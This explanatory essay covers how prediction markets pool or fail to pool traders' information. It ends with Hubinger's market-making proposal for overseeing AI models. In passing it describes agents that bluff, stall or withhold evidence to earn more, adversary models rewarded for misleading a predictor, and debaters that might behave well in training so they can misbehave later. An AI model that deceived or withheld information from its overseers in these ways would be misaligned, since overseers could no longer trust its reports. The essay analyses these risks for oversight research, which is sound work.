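|---|---|---|
| 110 | Yes | 1/6 |
| 101 | Yes | 1/6 |
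| 011 | Yes | 1/6 |
| 111 | No | 1/3 |
| 000 | No | 1/6 |

A trader who sees a 1 is left with two "yes" cases, with a total probability of 1/3, and 111, also with probability 1/3. A trader who sees a 0 is left with one "yes" case and 000, each with probability 1/6. Either way, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so every trader bids 0.5.

The market can answer the same question if all eight combinations are equally likely. A trader with a 1 then bids 0.5 and a trader with a 0 bids 0.25, so the first price reveals how many bits are 1. For the XOR, that uniform prior is the one that makes the market fail. An overseer who tests a market on one prior may therefore learn little about how it will do on another.

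A market can also get stuck after the price has revealed useful information. Suppose an intruder can break into a system if flaws 1 and 2 are both present, or if flaws 3 and 4 are. Each flaw independently has a 50% chance of being present, and four agents each know about a different flaw. An agent that has found its flaw bids 0.625, and one that has not bids 0.25. The price reveals the number of flaws, which settles the question unless there are exactly two, in which case the market gets stuck.

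When exactly two of the four flaws are present, there are six possible pairs, and two of them let the intruder in. An agent that has found its flaw knows that one of the other three is also present, and only one of those three would complete such a pair. An agent that has not found its flaw is left with three possible pairs, one of which lets the intruder in. All four agents bid 1/3 and keep bidding 1/3, whether or not the system is open to attack. Exactly two flaws are present in three eighths of all cases.

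The market fails here partly because it averages the bids. The agents would find the answer if they announced exact estimates one at a time. But the function is not a threshold function, so that format also fails under some prior. For example, if the only possible pairs are 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, and 2 and 4, all equally likely, every agent announces 0.5 from the start.

### How many rounds it takes

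For threshold functions, the price in the averaging market reaches the true value within n rounds. Each trader makes one of two bids, depending on its bit, and everyone can work out both. The average bid is therefore a linear function of the bits, so each announced price gives a linear equation that the true combination of bits must satisfy. An equation that rules out any combination reduces the dimension of the remaining set by at least one. The set starts with at most n dimensions, so this can happen at most n times.

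Feigenbaum and colleagues use the addition of two binary numbers to show that some threshold functions take at least n/2 rounds in the worst case. Each trader holds one digit, and the security pays $1 if the addition carries a 1 out of the leftmost column. Their prior gives this carry a probability of 1/2 whether or not a 1 comes in from the column to the right. When a 1 comes in, both digits in the column are 0 with probability 1/2, and the other three combinations have probability 1/6 each. When no 1 comes in, both digits are 1 with probability 1/2.

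In the first round, only the two traders in the leftmost column make bids that depend on their digits. If exactly one of those digits is 1, the final carry equals the carry from the next column, and the traders face the same problem with one column fewer. A thousand traders could need 500 rounds to find the answer, whereas one round would be enough if each trader posted its digit.

The upper limit of n rounds depends on the price being a plain average, and Feigenbaum and colleagues consider it perhaps their most fragile result. The threshold test is less fragile, since it also applies to a market scoring rule if traders are honest, and to markets in which several traders hold the same bit.

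### Signals of any kind

Agents usually hold more than one bit, and many questions have more than two possible answers. Ostrovsky's condition, adapted from work by Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas, covers these cases. A security is *non-separable* if, for some prior and price v, every trader expects the security to be worth v whatever signal the trader holds, although it is worth something else in some possible state. Otherwise, it is *separable*.

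Traders can agree on the value of a separable security only if that value is correct. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, prove that honest, myopic traders always reach the pooled answer in a finite number of rounds if the security is separable, and that for any other security there is some prior under which they fail to reach it. When the combined signals leave some uncertainty, the paper applies the separability condition to the pooled answer instead of the true value. For a yes/no question with one bit per trader, the separable securities are exactly the weighted threshold functions.

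Checking every prior is impossible, but an equivalent test resembles a vote. For a given price v, each trader gets a rule that turns its signal into a number. The numbers must add up to a positive total in every state where the security is worth more than v, and a negative total in every state where it is worth less. Ostrovsky shows that a security is separable exactly when such rules exist for every v.

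The XOR fails this test at a price of 0.5. Let a₀ and a₁ be the first trader's votes when it sees a 0 and a 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be the second trader's. To pass, a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀ must be positive, because those are the two "yes" states, and a₀ + b₀ and a₁ + b₁ must be negative, because those are the two "no" states. But each pair of sums adds up to a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁, which cannot be both positive and negative.

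The same test confirms three useful classes of separable security.

| Class | Example | Votes that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| One-state securities, which pay one amount in a single state and another amount in all others | "Did all ten components pass?" | 1 if the trader's signal fits that state, and −n if it rules the state out |
| Order statistics, such as the lowest, highest or middle of the traders' numbers | The median of nine cost estimates | For the median of an odd number of traders, 1 if the trader's number is above v, and −1 otherwise |
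| Functions that only rise, or only fall, with the sum of the traders' numbers | The total loss across all departments | The trader's number minus an equal share of the total at which the value crosses v |

A market can answer questions in these classes even if traders do not know one another's numbers, and the numbers can be correlated in any way. Threshold functions belong to the third class, because their answer switches from "no" to "yes" as a weighted sum rises.

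According to Ostrovsky, if every signal pushes the answer in a known direction, separability is guaranteed with two traders but not with more. The question about the four flaws is not separable, even though finding another flaw can only make a break-in easier.

### The same question, split differently

Whether a security is separable depends on who knows what as well as on the question. Suppose a security pays the number of faulty parts in a machine, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. One trader knows whether the number is at least 2, and the other knows whether it is odd. The security is separable under this split because the payoff is the sum of two amounts, each known to one trader: 2 if the number is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, plus 1 if it is odd and 0 otherwise.

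Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, give a split that makes a security with the same payoffs non-separable. One trader still knows whether the number of faulty parts is odd, but the other knows only whether it is a middle value (1 or 2) or an extreme (0 or 3). Suppose the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. If the number is even, the first trader thinks 2 is three times as likely as 0 and expects 1.5. If it is odd, 1 is three times as likely as 3, so the trader again expects 1.5. The second trader also expects 1.5, whether the number is a middle value or an extreme. They therefore agree on 1.5 faulty parts, which is impossible, although their combined information identifies the correct number.

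Splits like this can arise naturally. Chen and colleagues describe a local activist who knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and a political analyst who knows whether the candidate's results in the caucus and the presidential election will match, that is, whether the candidate will win both or lose both. The election result is then an XOR of what the two people know. If all four combinations of results are equally likely, each of them values a bet on the candidate winning the presidency at even odds.

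An overseer who does not know how the knowledge is split can rely on very few securities. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that only two kinds are separable under every split. One is the one-state security. The other pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and a single amount in between in all the rest. For any yes/no question with at least two "yes" states and two "no" states, there is a split and a prior for which the market fails.

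Letting traders buy more information does not always help. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that if a security pays a different amount in every state, the market can answer it however the knowledge is split, once information is cheap enough. This does not hold for yes/no questions with two or more states on each side. Suppose the traders all put the probability of "yes" at 99.99%. Correcting the last 0.01% would earn so little on average that none of them would pay even a small fee to check. If information were cheaper, the same problem would arise at a price still closer to 100%.

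### Traders who plan ahead

Feigenbaum and colleagues assumed that traders bid honestly. Ostrovsky instead lets traders mislead each other now to earn more later. The traders take turns under a market scoring rule, with no limit on the number of turns. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no trader can expect to earn more by switching strategy while the others keep theirs.

Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable security converges to its true value under every prior and in every Nash equilibrium. For any non-separable security, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price does not converge to the true value. Both results also hold in a model of an ordinary financial market in which some people trade for reasons unrelated to the security's value.

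The proof follows an outside observer who knows the prior and the traders' strategies and sees every announced estimate. The observer's probability for each state is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next announcement equals its current value. This holds because an observer who expected to raise a probability later should already have raised it. A martingale that stays between fixed limits converges, so the observer's probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, converge too.

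Suppose the traders converge to beliefs that still allow two different values for the security. Separability rules out all the traders agreeing on a price while the value is uncertain, so some trader's expectation must depend on its signal. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from z to its own expectation e gains (e − z)² on average. Since e varies with the signal and z does not, the average gain is at least the variance of e, whatever the current price. Some trader can therefore expect to earn at least a fixed amount from a single move, however late in the game.

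But a trader's expected earnings over the whole game are finite, so what it expects to earn from later turns must shrink toward zero. Eventually it would do better to make the profitable move at once and then repeat the current price forever, which costs nothing. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so the observer must end up certain of the true value. The price must end up at that value too, because otherwise even the observer could profit by correcting it, and so could any trader.

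The theorem guarantees that the price of a separable security converges to its true value, but for a non-separable security it shows only that convergence can fail in some equilibrium under some prior. In that equilibrium, everybody announces the same value v forever, which requires a prior that makes v everyone's honest estimate. Ostrovsky notes that for almost every prior, the price of a non-separable security also converges to the true value if the traders do not randomize. With finitely many states, there are only finitely many sets of states that the public might still consider possible. Under almost every prior, the security has a different average value on each of these sets, so a trader who knows more than the public has a different estimate. It is an open question whether the price also converges for almost every prior when traders randomize.

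The guarantee holds as the number of turns grows, but it sets no time limit, so traders may hold back what they know for a long time. Ostrovsky proves that an equilibrium exists when traders choose from a limited set of moves, but does not prove that one exists in the original game. The theorem also assumes that traders can work out what every announcement implies, but Galanis found that language models have missed the right price even on separable securities.

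### How fragile the failure is

A security is non-separable if the market fails under even one prior. Ostrovsky points out that any small change to the payoffs of the XOR security leaves it non-separable, because the market then fails under a slightly different prior. If the payoffs stay the same and the prior changes slightly, the market works, provided the traders state their estimates exactly.

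A slight bias was enough for Bob to infer Alice's bit from her estimate of the XOR. *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* (Ueda, 2020) proves that with such a bias, however small, a market can find the parity of any number of bits, provided the bits are independent and all have the same bias. The first price reveals how many of the bits are 1, though not who holds which bit. The traders then know whether that number is odd, so the second price is correct.

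Ueda's second result is that a market can answer every question whose answer depends only on the number of 1s, provided that the prior treats all traders alike and a trader's estimate depends at least slightly on its bit. The market fails on "exactly two of three" under the earlier prior because traders make the same estimate whether they hold a 1 or a 0. If we lower the probability of 111 from 0.333 to 0.32 and raise that of 000 from 0.167 to 0.18, traders with a 1 bid 0.51 and traders with a 0 bid 0.48, so the price reveals the number of 1s.

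How much a trader's estimate reveals depends on the size of the bias and the number of traders. For parity, if each bit is written as +1 or −1 and is +1 with probability 0.6, its average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The answer depends on the product of all n traders' bits, and the product of the other n − 1 traders' bits averages 0.2ⁿ⁻¹. The trader's estimate differs from 0.5 by half of this. With ten traders, the difference is 0.2⁹/2, or about 2.6 in ten million.

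| Number of traders | Difference from 0.5 if each bit is 1 with probability 0.51 | With probability 0.6 | With probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.00000008 | 0.0008 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.00000000000000026 | 0.00000026 | 0.067 |

If the market quotes prices in whole cents, four traders are enough to make it fail again at a probability of 0.6. They bid 0.504 or 0.496, and the price rounds to 0.50, so it doesn't reveal their bits. With ten traders, an error in the seventh decimal place of a single bid can hide the others' bits. Ueda warns that rounding, irrational traders and incomplete information could all lead a real market to the wrong state.

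Agents that learn probabilities from experience would need more than finer prices. To tell a frequency of 0.50000026 from 0.5 by even one standard error, an agent would need about four trillion past cases. Under the quadratic rule, moving the price from 0.5 to the exact estimate also earns less than a ten-trillionth of the largest possible penalty, so even a tiny trading cost would outweigh the gain. A market can therefore fail to find the parity of ten slightly biased bits because the price stops moving too early, because revealing a bit is unprofitable, or because the agents cannot make the inference.

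Although few priors defeat a market exactly, priors close enough to do so in practice are not rare, and they become more common as the pieces are spread over more agents. An ordinary prior can also defeat a market, as in the example of the four flaws, where each flaw had an even chance of being present.

### Traders who are unsure of the odds

So far, every trader has known the prior exactly. For an event without precedent, a trader may know only that the probability lies within some range. *Ambiguity-averse* traders judge each move by its expected payoff under the least favorable probability in that range. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024) found in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* that such traders can fail to aggregate their information even on a one-state security, which is separable under every split.

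Their example is a security that pays $1 if the United Kingdom votes to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. The other possible states are a vote to remain and a cancelled referendum. One trader knows whether the referendum has been cancelled, and the other knows whether the result is "remain". If the vote is to leave, the first trader can rule out cancellation and the second can rule out "remain", so together they know the answer.

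With a single prior that gives each state a probability of 1/3, the first trader announces 0.5. The second infers that the referendum went ahead and announces 1. Suppose instead that the traders consider any probability of "leave" from 0 to 1/3 possible, with the rest divided equally between the other two states, and that the market opens at 0. After the first trader rules out cancellation, its range for "leave" is 0 to 0.5.

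If this trader moves the price from 0 to y and the probability of "leave" is p, its expected payoff under the quadratic rule is 2py − y². In the least favorable case, p = 0, it loses y². Repeating the price of 0 has a payoff of 0, so the trader does that instead. It would also have repeated 0 if the referendum had been cancelled, so the second trader learns nothing and repeats 0 for the same reason. The price stays at 0 although the correct value is 1.

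Here, the first trader's signal does change what it believes, unlike in the XOR, where neither trader's estimate depends on its bit. The trader doesn't reveal the change because doing so looks like a bad bet to the trader. The failure persists even if the highest probability in the range is tiny, as long as the range still includes 0. Galanis and colleagues also give a more complicated example in which every state has a positive probability under every prior.

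The opening price, which is irrelevant in Ostrovsky's theorem, matters here. If it had been above 0, the first trader would have announced a number above 0 unless the referendum had been cancelled, and the second trader could then have worked out the answer. But a sponsor without information cannot tell which opening price is safe, and one with an interest in the result could choose a price that keeps the traders from working out the answer.

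Galanis and colleagues define a stricter condition, *strong separability*, that rules out such failures. It applies whenever public information has ruled out every state in which the security is worth a given price. In at least one of the remaining states, some trader must know for certain whether that price is too high or too low. For example, a security that pays $1 if the referendum takes place meets this condition, because the first trader always knows its value. The researchers prove that ambiguity-averse traders, whether myopic or planning ahead, are sure to reach the true value only if the security is strongly separable.

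They also tested the theory on 288 people, who traded in pairs on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Some participants knew that the urn held 30 red, 30 green and 30 blue balls, while others knew only a range for each color. When the security paid out only for red, the one-state case, prices were significantly less accurate among participants who knew only the ranges, and the opening price affected how well they did. When it paid out for red or green, which made it strongly separable, neither the uncertainty nor the opening price made a significant difference.

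Strong separability, the stricter condition, is less useful to an overseer who does not know how the information is split. One-state securities are separable under every split, but with three or more states, no security whose payoff varies is strongly separable under every split. A security that worked well with one group of traders can therefore fail with another, even if the question stays the same.

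## Do agents gain by revealing a piece that is useless on its own?

The traders in the referendum market kept quiet because they were unsure of the odds, but traders who know the odds exactly can also have a reason to do so. A market scoring rule pays a trader for improving the estimate, and a signal that matters only in combination with another trader's may not improve it. Whether and when a trader gains by revealing a signal depends on whether the traders' signals are substitutes or complements.

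### Who earns the money for half an answer

Suppose Alice and Bob trade on a yes-or-no question in a market that uses the logarithmic rule and opens at 0.5. Both hold the same bit, and that bit is the answer. Whoever trades first moves the estimate to 0 or 1 and earns ln 2, about 0.69. The other has nothing to add and earns nothing, so each wants to go first.

Now suppose the answer is the XOR of two fair bits, one held by Alice and one by Bob. Estimates alone can't convey these bits, so suppose the overseer adds a notice board where traders can post them, and assume for now that nobody can post a false one. If Bob posts his bit, the best estimate is still 0.5 and he earns nothing. Alice then combines his bit with hers, moves the estimate to the correct answer and earns all the money, 0.69, even though Bob's bit was just as necessary as hers.

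A market in which traders can only state estimates fails when it settles too early. The notice board removes that problem, but it doesn't reward Bob for posting. He earns nothing whether he posts or stays silent, so he might post, but even the smallest cost of posting would stop him. If he has another turn later, he is better off waiting, because Alice might post first and leave him to earn the 0.69, and Alice can reason the same way.

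Kong and Schoenebeck give a general formula for these payments. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who reveals a signal earns, on average, the mutual information between that signal and the answer, given everything already public, so one bit earns 0.69. The table applies the formula to four information structures, with each market opening at the prior probability.

| Information structure | Average pay for revealing first | Average pay for revealing second |
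|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same decisive bit | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two independent 80% tests | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| OR of two fair bits | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| XOR of two fair bits, posted openly | 0 | 0.69 |

Honest traders work out the OR easily, but each would earn more by letting the other go first. Self-interested agents can therefore have a reason to stall even on a question that honest agents find easy.

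### When traders rush

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies traders who take turns trading on a yes-or-no question under the logarithmic rule. They are risk-neutral, and all of them know how likely each combination of signals and answer is. In the simplest game with a real choice, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

Bob has only one turn, so he does best to report his true estimate. On her last turn, Alice also does best to report her true estimate, because she has nobody left to mislead. If she can infer Bob's signal from his report, the final estimate is the pooled answer whatever she did at the start. In that case the two traders' combined expected pay is fixed, and Alice earns the most by leaving Bob as little of it as possible.

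If the signals are independent given the answer, Alice does this by revealing everything at once. In the example of two tests for a hidden flaw, a positive result for Alice makes a positive result for Bob more likely. Once her result is public, his is less surprising and improves the estimate less. Hiding or blurring her result would only make his more valuable.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with signals of this kind, every trader reporting honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium for any finite number of traders, with or without a limit on the number of turns. With a limit, it is the only equilibrium if every signal changes its holder's estimate and different signals lead to different estimates. Without a limit, it is the only equilibrium that reveals everything after finitely many trades.

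### When traders stall or bluff

The opposite happens when signals are independent before anyone knows the answer, as with voters who make up their minds separately and together decide an election. In *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets* (2008), Dimitrov and Sami point out that a trader might profit by first misleading the others and then correcting their errors. The 2010 paper, which includes their results, shows that honest trading is not an equilibrium if signals are independent and some trader gets another turn after others have traded. If turns are unlimited, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades.

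Both results assume that changing one trader's signal always changes the pooled answer, whatever the others hold. The argument also works only if traders can infer a signal from an honest estimate. It therefore doesn't apply to the exact XOR in a market without a notice board, where honest estimates stay at 0.5 and carry no information to distort.

Chen and colleagues also give an example of bluffing. The answer is "yes" if two fair coins both land heads, so the market opens at 0.25. Alice sees one coin and trades first and third, while Bob sees the other and trades second. On her first turn, Alice may either report honestly or trade as if her coin had landed heads.

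Suppose Alice sees tails, so she knows the answer is "no". If she honestly moves the estimate to 0, she earns 0.29. If she bluffs by raising it to 0.5, she loses 0.41 on that trade. Half the time, Bob has heads and raises the estimate to 0.75. Alice then drops it to 0 and earns 1.39. The other half of the time, Bob has tails and moves the estimate to 0 himself, so she earns nothing more. On average, bluffing earns her 0.69 − 0.41, or about 0.29, the same as honesty.

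Bob stops at 0.75 because he knows that Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. If she bluffed less often, he would trust her more and bluffing would pay more than honesty. If she bluffed more often, bluffing would pay less than honesty. An overseer can therefore see the first two estimates both move in the wrong direction, even though Bob is honest and makes no mistakes.

Alice earns an average of 0.29 across heads and tails in this equilibrium, compared with 0.22 if she were always honest and Bob knew it. She would earn 0.35 by leaving the estimate at 0.25 until Bob had traded, but she can't do that in this example.

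Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, show that traders who are free to withhold their information can be expected to do so. They assume that signals are independent, the question is yes-or-no, and traders take a fixed number of turns in an order everyone knows. They also assume that every signal is informative whatever else is known, and that others can infer it from an honest report. In every equilibrium, a trader then reveals nothing until all those who finish earlier have taken their last turns.

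For example, suppose three agents trade in rotation for 30 turns. The agents whose last turns are 29 and 30 reveal nothing until those turns. The other agent may also wait until its last turn, 28. The estimate can therefore stay at its opening value for 27 turns and then reach the pooled answer in the last three. Gao and colleagues report that a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami confirmed the earlier predictions about rushing and stalling when participants knew the trading order in advance.

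### Substitutes, complements and everything in between

Most signals fit neither of these independence conditions. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, cover signals of any kind and any strictly proper scoring rule. Let V be the expected score of an honest forecaster with given information. Let A be Alice's signal, B Bob's, and A′ any partial or noisy version of Alice's. The signals are *strong substitutes* if

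V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A)

for every such A′, and likewise with the roles reversed. In words, Bob's signal is worth less the more people know about Alice's, however vague their knowledge. With more than two traders, the same must hold for every group of signals. For *strong complements*, the inequality is reversed. The *strict* versions rule out ties except in trivial cases. This is a stronger demand than comparing whole signals, because a trader can choose to reveal only part of what it holds.

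The results assume a finite number of turns, taken in an order that everyone knows, and a market that opens at the prior probability. They also assume that signals are *distinguishable*, meaning that a change in the signals pooled by any group of traders would change the group's estimate. Some of the results apply to all Nash equilibria, while others apply only to *perfect Bayesian* equilibria, in which each trader must also respond sensibly after an unexpected move.

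| Signals, if distinguishable | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict strong substitutes | In every Nash equilibrium, each trader reveals everything before the next trader's first turn |
| Not strong substitutes | For some trading order, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has this rush |
| Strict strong complements | In every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each trader reveals nothing until those who finish earlier have had their last turns |
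| Not strong complements | For some traders and some order, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has this delay |

When signals are substitutes, a trader who waits earns less from the same signal. It can avoid this by trading honestly now and never again, whatever the others do. When signals are complements, waiting is riskier because it helps only if the others reveal their signals in the meantime. They do, since everyone reports honestly on their last turn, but a trader has to be able to count on that, so the result for complements needs the narrower kind of equilibrium.

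The exact XOR is not distinguishable, because Bob's estimate is 0.5 whichever bit he holds. Kong and Schoenebeck handle this case by letting traders announce their signals as well as their estimates. In their version of the three-turn game, traders may withhold signals but not lie about them. If the signals are independent, it is an equilibrium for Bob to reveal his signal on the second turn and for Alice to wait until the third to reveal hers. With the XOR, Bob earns nothing whether or not he reveals his signal, so this equilibrium relies on him revealing it without a reward.

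If traders can post false bits, even a trader who wants to share may not be believed. Suppose Bob posts the wrong bit, and Alice believes him and moves the estimate to 0.99 for the wrong answer. On a later turn, Bob can move it to 0.99 for the right answer and earn ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Alice therefore has good reason to ignore any bit she cannot check, and the estimate again stays at 0.5.

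Signals can also combine both kinds. In the earlier example of a shared coin and two private bits, the coin moves the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9, and the two bits together determine the answer. Both agents know the coin, so each wants to report it first, which earns 0.37 on average. But the first agent to report a private bit earns nothing for it, and the other then earns 0.33 by reporting the second bit. An agent does best to report the coin at once and hold back its bit until the other agent has reported its own, which could earn it the full 0.69.

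This makes the false confidence in that example worse. Agents reviewing a company's accounts would hurry to report the clean audit opinion they can all see, and each would hold back the ledger entry that only it has seen. The estimate would move quickly at first and then stop, much as it would if the agents had nothing left to report.

The same incentives arise without a market. Chen and Waggoner apply their theory to a model of question-and-answer forums in which each participant posts once, and the prize goes to whoever's answer raises the value of the whole collection above a hidden threshold. Participants post early when their answers are substitutes and wait when they are complements. For example, if the answers were the two halves of an XOR, the second person to post would always win.

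### Late is different from never

The OR gives traders a reason to wait, but it is also separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem its price still converges to the true value. Both can hold because the theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes. The price can keep getting closer to the true value even if no finite number of trades is sure to reveal everything.

In Ostrovsky's model, infinitely many trades fit into a bounded period, so a delay of a thousand turns may take almost no time. In an oversight protocol, the same delay could take a long time, since each turn may require a model to write an argument or a person to read one. Ostrovsky also analyzes a financial market with a finite number of equally long trading periods. With one strategic trader, the last price of a separable security approaches the true value as the number of periods grows. With several, his proof needs an extra condition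 on the equilibria.

The result therefore depends on how the overseer ends the process. In the 30-turn example, an overseer who stopped after five turns without a change in the estimate would get only the opening estimate and learn nothing, while one who announced the final turn in advance and waited for it would get the pooled answer.

Another approach, proposed by Chen and colleagues, is to discourage waiting by multiplying gains and losses by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks as the rounds go by. In *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* (2008), Dimitrov described such discounting as one way to guarantee aggregation despite bluffing. For the OR, Alice can gain 0.22 now or 0.35δ after Bob has traded, so she prefers to reveal her bit at once if δ is below about 0.62. For the XOR, she can gain 0 now or 0.69δ later, so she prefers to wait however small δ is.

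The theorem behind the proposal has the same gap. Chen and colleagues divide the sum of the signals' separate values by their joint value, which gives 0.77 for the OR and 0 for the XOR. For two traders with independent signals, they prove that discounting makes the expected distance from the pooled answer shrink exponentially with the number of trades. The speed depends on the lowest value this ratio can reach during the game, and the proof requires that value to be above zero. Ostrovsky notes that Dimitrov and Sami gave no conditions that ensure this.

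Making the agents myopic would remove their reason to bluff or wait. But Bob would still have no reason to post his half of an XOR, because posting it earns no immediate reward.

### Why nobody looks for the first half

So far, the agents have had their signals from the start. An overseer who hands out files also needs the agents to read them, which takes effort or computing time. Suppose finding either half of an XOR takes effort worth 0.1. Finding both takes effort worth 0.2, and the two halves together are worth 0.69, so the search is worthwhile.

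Suppose Alice and Bob have one turn each, and Alice goes first. If she finds her half and posts it, she earns nothing and loses 0.1, so she doesn't look. Bob's half is useless without hers, so he doesn't look either. The market stays at 0.5, even though this time neither agent is hiding anything.

Drawing lots to decide who goes first helps only if the agents trust each other. If both search, and whoever goes first is willing to post, each can expect to earn half of 0.69, minus the search cost of 0.1, or about 0.25. Both searching is then an equilibrium, but so is neither searching, because an agent that searches alone loses 0.1.

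A single agent with both files would pay 0.2, earn 0.69 and solve the problem. The overseer created the difficulty by dividing the files. This suggests giving related files to the same agent, although the overseer may not know which ones are related. Paying the agents jointly for the final estimate would also change their incentives.

Agents do the opposite when their pieces of information are substitutes. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) models agents who can put in effort to get a signal sooner. It holds the total value of the first two reports fixed and varies how much of it comes from the first. In ordinary prediction markets, agents work harder to get their signals early when more of the value comes from the first report. The first report has none of the value when the answer is the XOR of two bits, and all of it when a single bit that anyone can find decides the answer.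 In the second case, several agents may put in effort to find the same bit.

An overseer could instead choose which pieces of information to pay for. Chen and Waggoner study a buyer with a limited budget who can check the value of any set of signals before buying. If the signals are substitutes, even in the weak sense that compares only whole signals, an efficient algorithm can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value. If they are complements, any algorithm that guarantees a positive fraction of that value needs a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of signals, even when the signals are independent fair bits.

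A computer could check all 499,500 pairs in a thousand files if it knew the value of each pair, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. If the answer is the parity of bits in ten of the files, any nine of those bits are useless without the tenth, so checking smaller sets doesn't help find the right ten. An overseer who pays for one file at a time, and continues only when the forecast improves, would stop after the first.

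## Can an overseer find the truth by training one model to predict its judgment and another to change it?

Evan Hubinger's market-making proposal relies on myopic agents and rewards them without anyone having to learn the true answer. It can find the XOR of two bits if one model has both bits and enough room to output them together. But if two models have one bit each, neither has an incentive to reveal its bit first.

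### How the training works

In *AI safety via market making*, the predicting model, M, estimates the probability that a human judge will answer "yes" at the end. The other model, the adversary, writes texts to shift that estimate, and M revises it after each one. Once M's estimate settles, or after a set number of rounds, the judge reads all the texts and gives a final probability.

M gets a logarithmic score for each prediction, with the judge's final probability used in place of the truth. The adversary's reward is the distance between M's predictions just before and just after the adversary's text, in either direction. After training, the overseer keeps M to answer questions and discards the adversary.

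Suppose the adversary knows both positive results in the earlier example of two 80% tests for a hidden flaw. If each text has room for one result, M's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.94, and the adversary earns 0.30 for the first text and 0.14 for the second. The judge reads both results and also says 0.94. M's penalties for its three predictions are 0.69, 0.30 and 0.22. To avoid the larger penalties, M has to learn to predict what the adversary will say and what probability the judge will give after reading it.

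The method also works for questions with open-ended answers. M then assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write. The worse M's old probabilities predict its new ones, the more the adversary earns.

### Why the final prediction might be right

Katja Grace had a similar idea in *How to buy a truth from a liar*, which suggests paying an untrustworthy expert each time they change your mind. The expert's most profitable plan must leave you with the correct conclusion. Otherwise, the expert could earn one more payment by showing you the remaining evidence.

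Hubinger makes the argument in terms of a betting market. A trader who can influence an event can buy shares in an outcome and then make it more likely. If the price is stable with such traders in the market, presumably none of them can change the odds any further. In market making, the event is the judge's final opinion, and the trader influences it with arguments. A stable prediction should therefore be what the judge would think after hearing every argument. Hubinger expects this to be closer to a considered opinion than the result of a debate, which covers only the two positions the debaters defend.

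Market making only partly resembles a prediction market. In a prediction market, many traders can each contribute a signal, and an outside event eventually shows who was right. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the estimate away from the truth loses money. In market making, the single adversary is rewarded as much for misleading M as for informing it. M's predictions are checked only against the judge's final opinion, so if the judge ends up wrong, M learns to predict the wrong answer.

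The scheme needs a myopic adversary because one that planned ahead could earn more by choosing the order in which it released evidence. Suppose there are two positive and two negative test results, so the pooled answer is 0.5, and the judge takes each text at face value. By alternating positive and negative results, the adversary could move M from 0.5 to 0.8 and back twice, earning 1.2 in total. A myopic adversary instead prints both positive results at once, which earns 0.44. It then does best by printing both negative results, which brings M back to 0.5. The process ends sooner because each text contains all the evidence that moves M in one direction.

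Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, had rejected Grace's scheme because a liar who planned ahead would split the evidence into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger answers that other oversight proposals also need some form of myopia. Debaters, for example, must not plan beyond the current debate, or they might behave well in training so that they can misbehave later. An overseer would have to find out how far ahead they plan. In market making, the overseer only has to detect whether a model plans beyond a single step, which Hubinger thinks is easier. M would help the judge check this.

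Hubinger also suggests keeping a copy of the adversary as it was when it wrote each text. A later adversary could question that copy and expose a lie. M's prediction would then return to where it was before the lie, so the later adversary would get as much reward for exposing the lie as the earlier one got for telling it. If lies were always exposed, M would learn to ignore them, and adversaries would no longer be rewarded for lying.

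### What the judge could settle in theory

A judge who can add only two numbers at a time could use M to add up a thousand numbers. Hubinger lets the adversary cite M's predictions on other questions, so the adversary can give the judge M's predicted total for each half of the list, and the judge adds the two. M's predictions for the halves depend on its predictions for quarters, and so on down to single numbers, which the judge can read directly. If M were right about all shorter lists but wrong about this one, the adversary could earn a reward by showing the judge the correct addition. M's predictions therefore can't settle until they are right for every list.

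Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) extends this reasoning to computation in general. A complexity class groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. R, the largest class in the post, contains every yes-or-no question that some computer program is certain to answer eventually. The judge considers only arguments that describe one step of the program and cite M's prediction for the resulting state.

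The judge can check a single step, so when the program is about to finish, only the correct argument passes. If M is right whenever k steps remain, it must also be right when k + 1 remain, because the judge can check the extra step and M is right about the rest. By induction, M is right about the program's answer from the start.

The program's memory may grow too large for anyone to read, so the proof allows texts to contain pointers, which are short references to passages of any length. The post proves only that market making without pointers reaches EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), shows the same for amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. Amplification with pointers also reaches R, so these results show no advantage for market making.

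The proofs assume that the models have unlimited computing power and reach the best possible score. They also assume that the judge can consult M freely, knows which program to check, and ignores every other kind of argument. A commenter objected that the proofs don't establish that real models would be safe, because nobody can build the optimal ones they describe. Hubinger replied that the results are better read as analogies for how powerful each proposal could be, and that real models need guarantees that hold before they reach the optimum.

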